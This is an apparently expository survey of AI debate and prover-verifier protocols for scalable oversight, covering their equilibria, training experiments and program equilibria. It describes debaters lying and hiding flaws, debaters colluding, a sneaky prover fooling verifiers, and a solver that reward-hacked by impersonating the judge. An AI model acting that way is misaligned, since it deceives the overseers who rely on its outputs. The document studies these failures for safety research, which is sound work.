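In a zero-sum debate, a debater caught in a lie has no reason to admit it, since any further argument might still win. Abram Demski proposes a different scoring system in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. A debater gets 1 point for a statement that convincingly defeats the previous one, loses 2 if their own statement is defeated, and gets 0 for conceding.

After each turn, the debate ends with probability *p*. A false rebuttal that the opponent is certain to expose if there is a next turn has an expected score of 1 − 2(1 − *p*), which is negative if *p* is below 1/2. If a defeat subtracted only 1 point instead of 2, as in a zero-sum game, the expected score would be 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, and lying would always be better than conceding.

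Honesty is an equilibrium under this system, but there may be other equilibria. If a debater can always find a bad rebuttal that convinces the judge, the game resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each debater can gain 1 by making the other lose 2. A debater that distrusts its opponent may then do best by conceding immediately, even when it is right.

Kovařík had objected to such changes because they can reward silence. Suppose pointing out a flaw would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but has a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the debater does better to ignore the flaw. Irving and colleagues similarly argue that two debaters that both earn a reward for seeming honest can collude on lies that agree with each other. Demski later added a note conceding that the essay gives little reason to prefer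 its scoring. If a liar can keep finding convincing replies forever, a human judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The PSPACE result also assumes that the debaters can compute anything. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which can arise when they can't. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. To support this, it divides all the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor.

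Both debaters can tell with a quick test that the number is not prime, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. But the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which one. No known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, so the opponent can only guess. If the liar divides its claim into ten parts at each of six levels and hides one flaw, a guessing opponent finds it once in a million debates. Such arguments also arose unprompted in earlier debate experiments.

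The original game's equilibrium, in which a liar loses, still exists. But the honest side's winning policy now includes a calculation that neither debater can carry out. Among the policies the debaters can run, lying may be a best response.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this problem by making one debater, the proposer, write out every step of its argument. The other debater, the critic, names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The critic can find an error by going through the steps, which takes about as long as the original calculation.

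An honest debater therefore needs only polynomial time and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. No policy can do better than always winning, so honesty is a dominant strategy for the side that is right. The number of human judgements does not depend on the length of the argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies a related measure, the number of bits of the debate that the judge has to read.

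People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse judgements that are partly random. In their example, the proposer is an AI system that reviews research on caffeine and learning and excludes one study as flawed. It has to predict what share of human raters would agree, say three quarters. When the critic objects, raters look at the study, and the proposer loses if their verdicts are too far from its prediction.

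How the argument continues may then depend on a random outcome, which neither debater should be able to choose. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that a dishonest debater could pick a series of convenient outcomes, each plausible on its own but together very unlikely. In the 2023 protocol, each side supplies a random number without seeing the other's, and the two numbers together determine the outcome. The protocol keeps the numbers secret by asking separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate, a technique called *cross-examination*.

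The guarantee for random judgements requires that small errors do not build up. Suppose that changing every human probability by at most *δ* changes the probability of the final answer by less than *Kδ*. The number of judgements then grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. Even *K* = 1 requires roughly 20 million judgements of a single step with the constants printed in the protocol. The protocol also guarantees only that honesty wins with probability at least 3/5, so the debate has to be repeated to get a reliable result. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the protocol with a simpler ending, in which the proposer wins if the critic never objects.

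The main limitation is that the proposer has to write out an argument that people could check in full. A system that wrote a large program would have to explain every part of it in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. Some true answers may have no such argument of a practical length.

### An estimator that follows the prover

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, again lets a debater divide its argument into parts as the debate goes on. The prover divides a claim into subclaims. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and after a fixed number of rounds a human judges the last subclaim.

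In each round, the prover's expected payoff is proportional to the size of the estimator's error, and is positive if the prover named the direction of the error correctly and negative if it did not. Suppose the prover has hidden one false subclaim among 100, and neither side can find it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 99 per cent chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimator is off by only 1 percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing. The prover now has to locate the flaw to profit.

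But an honest prover could have the same difficulty. If a claim requires all 100 subclaims to be true, an estimator can reject it by assuming that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. When all the subclaims are true, the estimator is completely wrong to reject the claim, even though the 99% probability it gives each subclaim is almost right.

The protocol therefore works only for *ρ-stable* arguments, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong. The claim that needs all 100 subclaims has *ρ* = 100. The possible reward also grows by a factor of *ρ* in each round, so an honest prover gains more when it exposes a false estimate than it lost earlier.

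The guarantee applies to approximate Stackelberg equilibria in which the prover leads and the estimator follows. If the prover can divide the problem in a *ρ*-stable way and solve every subclaim on almost all questions, then in every such equilibrium it answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of the questions correctly, where *ε* measures how strictly the assumptions hold. For example, to guarantee 95 per cent correct answers with *ρ* = 4 and four levels of rewards, each assumption may fail on at most one question in 25,600.

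The estimator has to choose its policy after the prover does because the proof builds the estimator's policy from the prover's. The construction starts by giving all combinations of answers the same probability. It then corrects these estimates until no test based on the prover's policy can distinguish them from the truth. The resulting estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, provided each claim has few subclaims, but it may fail against a different prover. The construction also uses the true answers, so it proves that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one.

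This result is consistent with the rule that Nash and Stackelberg equilibria coincide in zero-sum games, because that rule assumes players can randomise over policies, and here each side chooses a single model. It is also consistent with the prover-verifier games in which a leading prover revealed nothing, since here the judging rules are fixed before either debater chooses its policy.

The guarantee holds only on average over questions because the estimates are accurate only on average. On a particular question, the estimator may be badly wrong and the prover may profit from a false answer. False answers lower the prover's payoff on average, so it does best to answer nearly all questions correctly, but the judge can't tell from the guarantee which answers are false.

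When arguments are unstable, the protocol tends to reject true claims but does not accept false ones, so it remains safe. The 2025 version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

### Honesty as a dominant strategy on each question

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then replaced the estimator with a simpler critic. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a protocol with five steps:

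1. The proposer answers the question yes or no.
2. It divides the question into subclaims and marks each one true or false. A rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as a majority vote, must turn these marks into the proposer's answer.
3. The critic calculates how sensitive the answer is to errors in the marks. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit *ρ*, the proposer loses immediately.
4. Otherwise the critic picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
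5. After *d* rounds, a human judges the last subclaim. The proposer wins if its mark is right.

Suppose the question is whether most of the published papers in a field support a certain method, and the proposer marks two thirds of them as supporting it. If no more than half do, the proposer must have marked at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers falsely. The critic needs no information about which papers these are. It picks at random from the two thirds marked as supporting the method, so its chance of picking a falsely marked one is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

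Now suppose the proposer says that 50 of 99 papers support the method. A single false mark would be enough to make that conclusion wrong, and the critic would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. The protocol therefore rejects the argument as too sensitive, even if all 50 papers really do support the method. We can calculate the same figures for other claims about the 99 papers:

| Papers marked as support | False marks needed for a wrong conclusion | Minimum chance of picking a false mark | Sensitivity |
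|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

With a limit of *ρ* = 4, the proposer needs at least 66 supporting papers.

The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, which comes from the study of how many inputs an algorithm has to read. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that every set of changes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

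The critic picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is wrong, correcting all the proposer's false marks would reverse it, so the false marks have a total weight of at least 1. The critic therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*. This works for any rule that combines subclaims, and the condition on the true answers is equivalent to *ρ*-stability.

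An argument is sensitive if many subclaims could each overturn it. In the prime number example, the liar says that none of the intervals contains a factor, so a factor in any of them would refute the argument. With 100 intervals, the sensitivity is 100, and the critic can reject the argument without finding the factor. If an honest debater instead says that the number is not prime and marks one interval as containing a factor, the argument depends on that one subclaim, so its sensitivity is 1 and the critic knows which subclaim to pick.

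A long mathematical proof fails the test because an error in any step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the prover-estimator paper that debaters could give the mathematical parts of an argument as machine-checkable proofs and debate only the rest.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is exactly true of a proposer that knows the right answer and has an argument with low enough sensitivity, because it wins whatever the critic does. It is only approximately true of the critic, because a critic that knew which paper the proposer always lies about would do better to pick that paper every time than to choose at random. But if the debate is repeated often enough, choosing at random also catches a wrong answer almost every time, so no other policy can do much better. Neither side needs to know the other's policy, and the guarantee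 holds on each question separately.

### The cost of checking

A single debate catches a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*^*d*, because the critic may have to pick a false subclaim in each of the *d* rounds. The number of debates needed is therefore of order *ρ*^*d*, times a factor that depends on how certain the judge wants to be. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, one debate catches a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/64, and 300 debates catch it with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Each debate needs at most one human judgement, so 300 debates need at most 300, whereas checking the whole tree would take about 970,000 human judgements if every claim had 99 subclaims.

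Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, a checker must consult human judgement at least 0.8*ρ*^*d* times (52 times in this example) to be right 90 per cent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree of subclaims and has an honest critic to help it. This is because two sets of human judgements can lead to opposite conclusions while differing on only a few questions, and a checker that asks none of those questions cannot tell them apart.

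This count includes every time the critic consults its own prediction of what a person would say. In doubly-efficient debate, a person may judge only a single step, but the critic must first search the full argument. The lower bound therefore applies to the total work of checking, which includes more than human time.

The lower bound also requires that the questions at the ends of the tree all be different and that human judgement be a *black box*, meaning the checker can learn about it only by asking. Li and colleagues conclude that a better protocol would have to relax the black-box assumption. Classical interactive proofs get much of their power from access to the code of the calculation they check, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could read human judgement the same way.

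The protocol assumes that people can recognise a valid division into subclaims and that each final question has one fixed human answer. That answer counts as the truth, so if people consistently get a question wrong, an "honest" debater has to repeat their mistake. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges, which helps only if the judges don't all make the same mistake. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some unknown set of questions.

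### Proofs from a single system

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They ask whether a single prover can convince a verifier of the result of a long calculation that relies on human judgement. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed earlier that this is impossible in general. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

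Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the calculation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a share *ε* of the human answers are wrong. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the prover lists all the questions and the answers it says people would give. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic code that prevents it from changing the list later. It then uses a standard cryptographic method to prove that the calculation gives the claimed result with this list. The verifier chooses some entries at random, and people check them.

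If more than a share *ε* of the entries are wrong, random checks will probably find an error. With *ε* = 5 per cent, 60 checks find one 95 per cent of the time. If fewer entries are wrong, the result is right anyway. This protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Another version also works against unlimited provers, but it needs more communication and usually more human judgements. If the answers instead come from a source that follows a simple algebraic formula (a low-degree polynomial), such as the database in Chen and colleagues' example, one query is enough and the calculation need not be robust.

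Li and colleagues note that, for a single step, robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. When the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support a method, the conclusion survives up to 16 errors, or about 16 per cent of the answers. A verifier that samples all the papers evenly therefore needs about six checks to expect to find an error, compared with about four for a critic that samples only the 66 supporting papers. Each approach covers some cases that the other does not. The single prover needs a complete description of the calculation at the start, while the debaters can work out their subclaims as they go.

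A single prover has no second debater to collude with, so there is no equilibrium between debaters to find. The verifier commits to its checks, and the prover responds. But the verifier has nobody to point out a rare mistake. If one wrong clause among 10,000 would make a contract unacceptable, random checks would probably miss it. In a debate, a critic that had read the whole contract could show the judge that clause.

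## Does training reach the equilibrium that the theory describes?

The theorems about provers and debaters describe the policies that both sides would settle on if each could find its best one. In practice, developers find policies by training, and each training step changes a model's weights slightly in a direction that would have earned more reward against the opponent's current policy. But training changes the opponent too, so the players may never reach a good equilibrium even if one exists. When a trained pair ends up with bad policies, the cause may be the incentives (the equilibrium itself is bad), the optimiser (the procedure that changes the weights), the judge that provides the reward, or the task.

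### Learning in circles

In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half of the time. Suppose the player who wants the coins to match chooses heads with probability 1/2 + *x*, and the other player with probability 1/2 + *y*. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the first player's average payoff is 4*xy* and the second's is −4*xy*. The first player therefore gains by moving *x* in the direction of *y*, and the second by moving *y* in the direction opposite to *x*. If both take a *gradient step* (a small change in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest) at the same time, then

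new *x* = *x* + *sy* and new *y* = *y* − *sx*,

where *s* is proportional to the step size. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, *x*² + *y*², by 1 + *s*². With *s* = 0.1, the players circle the equilibrium once every 63 steps and finish each lap 37 per cent further away. If they start at a distance of 0.1, one of them is choosing the same face every time after a little over five laps.

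If the players take turns, so that the second responds to the first's new *x*, they keep circling the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance. A pull towards a fixed policy can end the circling. If every simultaneous step also shrinks *x* and *y* by 1 per cent, the squared distance from the equilibrium falls by about 1 per cent per step and the players spiral inwards. Reinforcement learning for language models often includes such a pull, as a penalty for moving away from the original model. If that model's policy is not the equilibrium, a weak pull leaves the players near the equilibrium but not at it.

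### What average play guarantees

A player's *regret* is the extra payoff it would have earned by always playing the best single action, given what the others did. Under a *no-regret* algorithm, the average regret per round approaches zero, whatever the opponents do. One such algorithm gives each action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have done well in the last round, and then picks each action with probability proportional to its weight.

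If all players use no-regret algorithms, the record of their joint play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are probability distributions over combinations of actions in which no player would gain on average by switching to one fixed action for every draw. Suppose two drivers play Chicken. A driver gets 4 for daring while the other swerves, 1 for swerving while the other dares, 3 if both swerve and −4 if both dare. If they alternate who dares, each averages 2.5. Against this record, a driver would average 2 by always swerving and 0 by always daring, so the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But each driver dares half of the time, and those separate frequencies are not an equilibrium. If the drivers dared independently at that rate, they would crash in a quarter of the rounds and average only 1, and either could get 2 by always swerving.

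In two-player zero-sum games, the players' separate average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each player's average regret is at most *ε*. Then the first player's average payoff is at least its best possible payoff against the second's average policy, minus *ε*. It is also at most the lowest payoff the second could hold it to against the first's average policy, plus *ε*. If both played their average policies, neither could gain more than 2*ε* by switching to another policy. The writer and reviewer from the first example are not in a zero-sum game, but the Nash equilibrium happens to be the only coarse correlated equilibrium of their game, so average play would still approach it.

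This guarantee is of limited use for language models because it covers the average over all of training, while developers usually deploy the last version, which may be at any point on the circle. Averaging the weights of several networks doesn't average their policies. The standard proofs also assume that a player's payoff is a simple function of the quantities it adjusts, but a network's payoff isn't a simple function of its weights. Developers can get some of the benefit of averaging by keeping old versions of a model and training its opponent against all of them.

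### Training a leader and a follower

Developers can imitate a game with a leader by updating the leader more slowly than the follower, or by letting the follower train until it is close to a best response before each change to the leader. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a leader update that combines the ordinary gradient, which holds the follower fixed, with a term that accounts for how the follower will respond. If the leader uses this update and the follower learns much faster than the leader, training that starts near a local Stackelberg equilibrium converges to its neighbourhood with high probability.

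Learning more slowly than the other system is not enough by itself to secure the leader's payoff. Suppose the writer adapts almost instantly, while the reviewer slowly adjusts its checking rate by following the ordinary gradient. When the rate is below two thirds, the writer works quickly, and each extra check gains the reviewer 3. When the rate is above two thirds, the writer is careful, and each check the reviewer drops gains it 1. The rate therefore hovers around two thirds. The upward steps are three times as large as the downward ones, so they cancel only if the writer works quickly a quarter of the time. The reviewer then averages −1, its Nash payoff, instead of the leader's −2/3. To get −2/3, it would have to anticipate the writer's response and hold its checking rate just above two thirds.

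For a large network, calculating the second part of the update exactly takes too much computation, because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each of the follower's weights. An approximation called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) takes less computation but may fail to converge. The experiments below leave out the second part. This omission matters less in zero-sum games, because once the follower has reached a best response, small changes by the follower no longer affect either player's payoff, so the second part is zero.

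A dominant strategy should be easier to learn, since the player can improve without tracking its opponent. If one action is better than every other by at least *δ* in every round, each use of another action adds at least *δ* to the player's regret, so a no-regret learner must almost stop using the others. This is a practical argument for debate protocols like that of Li and colleagues, in which honesty is a dominant strategy for a proposer with a suitable argument. But learning can stall if the dominant action is better only against some opponents. For example, if checks took no effort, checking everything would be dominant for the reviewer. Against a careful writer, though, checking and passing would earn the same, so training would not push the reviewer toward checking.

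### Early experiments with provers and verifiers

Anil and colleagues studied the simple task described earlier, in which the prover either reveals the input, which is 0 or 1, or sends a blank. They proved that if both players learn at the same time, gradient descent reaches the good protocol whenever the prover starts with a positive probability of sending each available message. If the prover leads, it ends up sending only blanks, as the theory predicts.

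In 2021 experiments by Anil and colleagues, small networks learned this task and the search for a blue plus sign. The researchers aimed for a Nash equilibrium because the leader's full update required too much computation, and in the simple task they updated the verifier five times for every update of the prover. To test whether the result was also a verifier-led equilibrium, they froze the verifier and then either kept training the prover or optimised the messages directly to fool it. The incentives and the optimiser both worked on these small tasks. The verifier still accepted all the true claims and rejected all the false ones, except for about 1 per cent of the false claims in the plus-sign task when they optimised the messages directly. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

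In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained language models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. In each round, they trained a small verifier on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, then trained a new prover to convince it in both helpful and sneaky roles. Every round restarted from the original weights, so only the verifier's training data carried over. The sneaky prover eventually found wrong solutions as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones, but this took longer in later rounds. After the first round, separately trained attackers given 8,000 steps to find an exploit all failed against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, but verifiers with a thousandth remained exploitable until round 4.

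Kirchner and colleagues found that the reward matching their theorem trained worse than one that broke its assumptions. The theorem's reward always ranks solutions that fit the prover's role above the rest. With it, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed did not rise steadily. They suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to spot errors. The more successful reward gave the lowest score to any solution that was less convincing than average, even if it fitted the role. The poor training with the theorem's reward was therefore partly due to the optimiser.

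The verifier's size also mattered. Training was unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and a verifier of equal size did not become more robust over the rounds. With sizes in between, people who had 45 seconds per solution judged the final helpful prover's work as accurately as the original model's, even though the helpful prover solved more problems. It still solved fewer than a prover trained only for correct answers, whose solutions people found hard to follow.

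Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on a harder task, deciding whether a Python program met its specification. GPT-4o served as the provers and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone. The best two raised accuracy by around 11 per cent, and in these the verifier could question one or two provers over several rounds.

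Hammond and Adam-Day trained the models by *expert iteration*, which here means generating many conversations and fine-tuning on those with a correct verdict. In the debate protocol and in the verifier trained alone, the verifier accepted few programs at the start, so the fine-tuning data contained few acceptances and each round strengthened the bias towards rejection. Replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the true answers greatly reduced this effect and improved the worst-case performance of every protocol, especially debate. The game had not changed, so the original failure came from the optimiser. In a separate task about comparing networks of points, only the protocol with one prover and several rounds of questions improved. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has a simple solution if the verifier can ask questions.

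### A prover that barely learned

Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first significant improvement, on questions about stories.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the prover-estimator protocol, whose guarantee applies to equilibria in which the prover leads. They used questions about long passages and started both players from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They updated the estimator after each batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, and updated the prover by reinforcement learning only once every five batches. They used a stronger language model in place of the human judge.

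Neither player made clear progress in 100 iterations. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Runs with 3- and 8-billion-parameter models did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it could read the passage.

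Guan and Hou's measurements show that the prover's policy hardly moved from the original model's, so it failed to learn rather than converging to a bad equilibrium. They conclude more broadly that the players converged to degenerate or uninformative play, and blame a structural mismatch between the incentives and gradient-based training. But the theorem assumes that the prover can divide a claim into sensible subclaims, which this prover often couldn't do. The estimator failed even though it was trained on the stronger model's verdict on each subclaim, which is more help than the protocol provides. The rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations. The fault was in the optimiser, the substitute judge and a task that was too hard for models of this size. The experiment provides little evidence about the protocol's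 incentives, because no player became good enough to exploit them.

### Searching instead of training

Generating many outputs and keeping the best, called *best-of-N* sampling, is much cheaper than retraining a model. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by researchers at Arcadia Alignment, used it to imitate debate training. For each question, the proposer wrote 50 solutions, the critic wrote 50 critiques of each solution, and the proposer wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge then scored every combination. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters, each question required about 52,500 calls and cost roughly $500.

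The team could then vary how hard each side optimised without generating anything new. If the proposer draws 10 of its 50 solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the highest-scoring one, it picks the top solution 1 − (49/50)¹⁰ = 18 per cent of the time. With 20 draws, this rises to 33 per cent. The critic picks the critique that lowers the judge's score most, and the proposer picks the solution with the highest score after such a critique. This is backward induction on a small tree, with the proposer moving first.

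The team used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. Without a critic, more optimisation on the programming questions raised the judge's scores while the solutions became less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect in programming and reduced it in mathematics. Adding a rebuttal further helped in programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy in mathematics. In mathematics, letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate.

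Optimising the critic made no measurable difference to accuracy, so most of the benefit came from having any critic. The judge caused the original failure. The task may explain why optimising the critic did not help, since the proposer was already close to the maximum score in some settings. The method also tends to understate what a critic can learn, because it can only choose among critiques the model already writes, and Sonnet had to write them without reasoning first. Sonnet often listed several flaws and then withdrew them, which made the judge suspicious of any real flaw it found later.

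*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a model defends its own answer without a critic. For three of five pairs of debater and judge, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. It had no effect for the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could check whether both conditions hold before paying for a training run.

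### Debate training in August 2026

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative training experiment so far, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. In the baseline, a solver wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, and the judge read its critique before voting. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

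In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90 per cent of its solutions did so by 30 per cent of the way through training. Debate prevented this. Accuracy rose to 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the true answers. Debate's peak was only slightly higher than the baseline's, and the comparison comes from seven runs. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers who have no true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

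Kenton and colleagues also checked for cycling by playing each version of the solver and the critic against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. In a cycle like the one in matching pennies, each new version would keep beating the opponent's older versions although neither was improving overall. The solver improved against a fixed critic for about the first 40 per cent of training, and the critic improved against a fixed solver for about the first 25 per cent. After that there was no consistent trend and no clear cycling. The team had cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable.

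The critic did not become honest. Its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one, and by late in training it rarely conceded. When critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every debate with long ones that swayed the judge, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The successful runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Both the incentives and the judge were at fault, since the game rewards unfair criticism and the judge accepted it.

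Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, accept part of this. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the truth. Only the solver's first answer is used in deployment, so they don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. They are less comfortable with a critic that wins by using capital letters and demanding a rejection.

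Two further tests suggest that the judge is a limiting factor. In one, the team weakened the judge by removing its reasoning. The judge made more mistakes, but a rebuttal from the solver almost made up for the lost accuracy. In the other, the team rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the *correct* verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although a critic trained to give its own verdict learned to do so well. The critic could evidently learn to recognise errors but had trouble convincing the judge of them.

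Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, which seems to contradict the best-of-N result. This is probably because reinforcement learning can discover tricks that the original model would almost never produce, and a fixed critic can't learn to counter them. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) also found that a critic trained alongside the generator worked better than a fixed one, on factual writing and code. In that setup, an external check decides whether the critic's objection is right, so the critic gains nothing by raising false objections.

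### Nash and Stackelberg learning from human preferences

The choice of solution concept also changes how developers train a model on human preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score each answer, and the language model learns to write high-scoring answers. A single score per answer cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

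Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. A majority of 65 per cent then prefers A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. No answer beats both of the others. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, compare three ways to proceed. Applied to this example, and leaving out the pull towards the original model, they give:

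| Method | Resulting policy |
|---|---|
| Reward model that saw only A–B and B–C comparisons | Always A |
| Reward model that saw only B–C and C–A comparisons | Always B |
| Nash | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |
| Stackelberg | Leader writes A; follower answers A with C, C with B, and B with A |

The reward model's choice depends on which comparisons people happened to make. The Nash method looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. It treats training as a game between two policies that answer at the same time, each trained to write the answer that people prefer. The result doesn't depend on which pairs people compared, but the model has to choose its answers at random.

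In the Stackelberg method, the leader writes an answer, and the follower reads it and tries to write one that people like better. The leader chooses A because its worst defeat, 60 per cent to 40 against C, is narrower than the worst defeat of any other answer. The follower sees the leader's actual output, not just its policy, so the leader gains nothing by randomising.

This difference also changes the algorithm. The Nash method looks for one policy that no other policy beats, while Pásztor and colleagues train a leader and a follower together, with separate step sizes so that the follower can adapt faster. The follower's task is also more stable, because the best reply to a given answer doesn't change when the leader's policy does.

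The follower is still useful after training. A user who rejects the first answer can ask the follower for another and then a third, which in the example gives the sequence A, C, B. People would then see their favourite after 1.95 answers on average, compared with about 3.4 if they drew repeatedly from the Nash policy. In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the leader did about as well as the Nash policy, and the follower's revisions beat both the Nash and the reward-model baselines. The follower also improved answers from models it had not trained with.

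## What changes when systems can read or simulate each other's policies?

In leader-follower games, only the follower responds to the other side's policy. Software lets both sides respond, because two developers can each submit a program that reads the other's code before acting.

A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither developer gains by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004. The developers are the players, and the programs only carry out their instructions. Both developers must commit to their programs, because reading a program is useless if its owner can replace it afterwards.

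### Cooperating with an exact copy

The usual example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the programs play once. In the version used by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, the payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting is dominant if neither side can see the other's policy. Suppose both developers submit CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate, and each developer gets 2. If one developer submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the developer who switched gets at most 0, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

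CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text rather than behaviour. If one developer adds a comment or renames a variable, both programs defect, even though both developers wanted to cooperate. The developers have to agree on the exact file in advance.

### Cooperating on a proof

FairBot avoids this problem by working out what the opponent will do. It cooperates if it can prove, in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. The formal system proves only true statements, so FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Duclaux and colleagues study a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length.

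The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that this looks like an infinite regress, which would leave both programs defecting.

The two FairBots cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *P* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". It follows from the code that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true, because both programs would find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*", it can prove *P* itself. So *P* has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate.

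The theorem's own proof uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself: "If *S* is provable, then *P*."

1. Suppose *S* is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *S* is provable.
2. According to *S*, this implies *P*. The system can therefore prove *P*.
3. The code guarantees that *P* is true if it is provable, so *P* is true.
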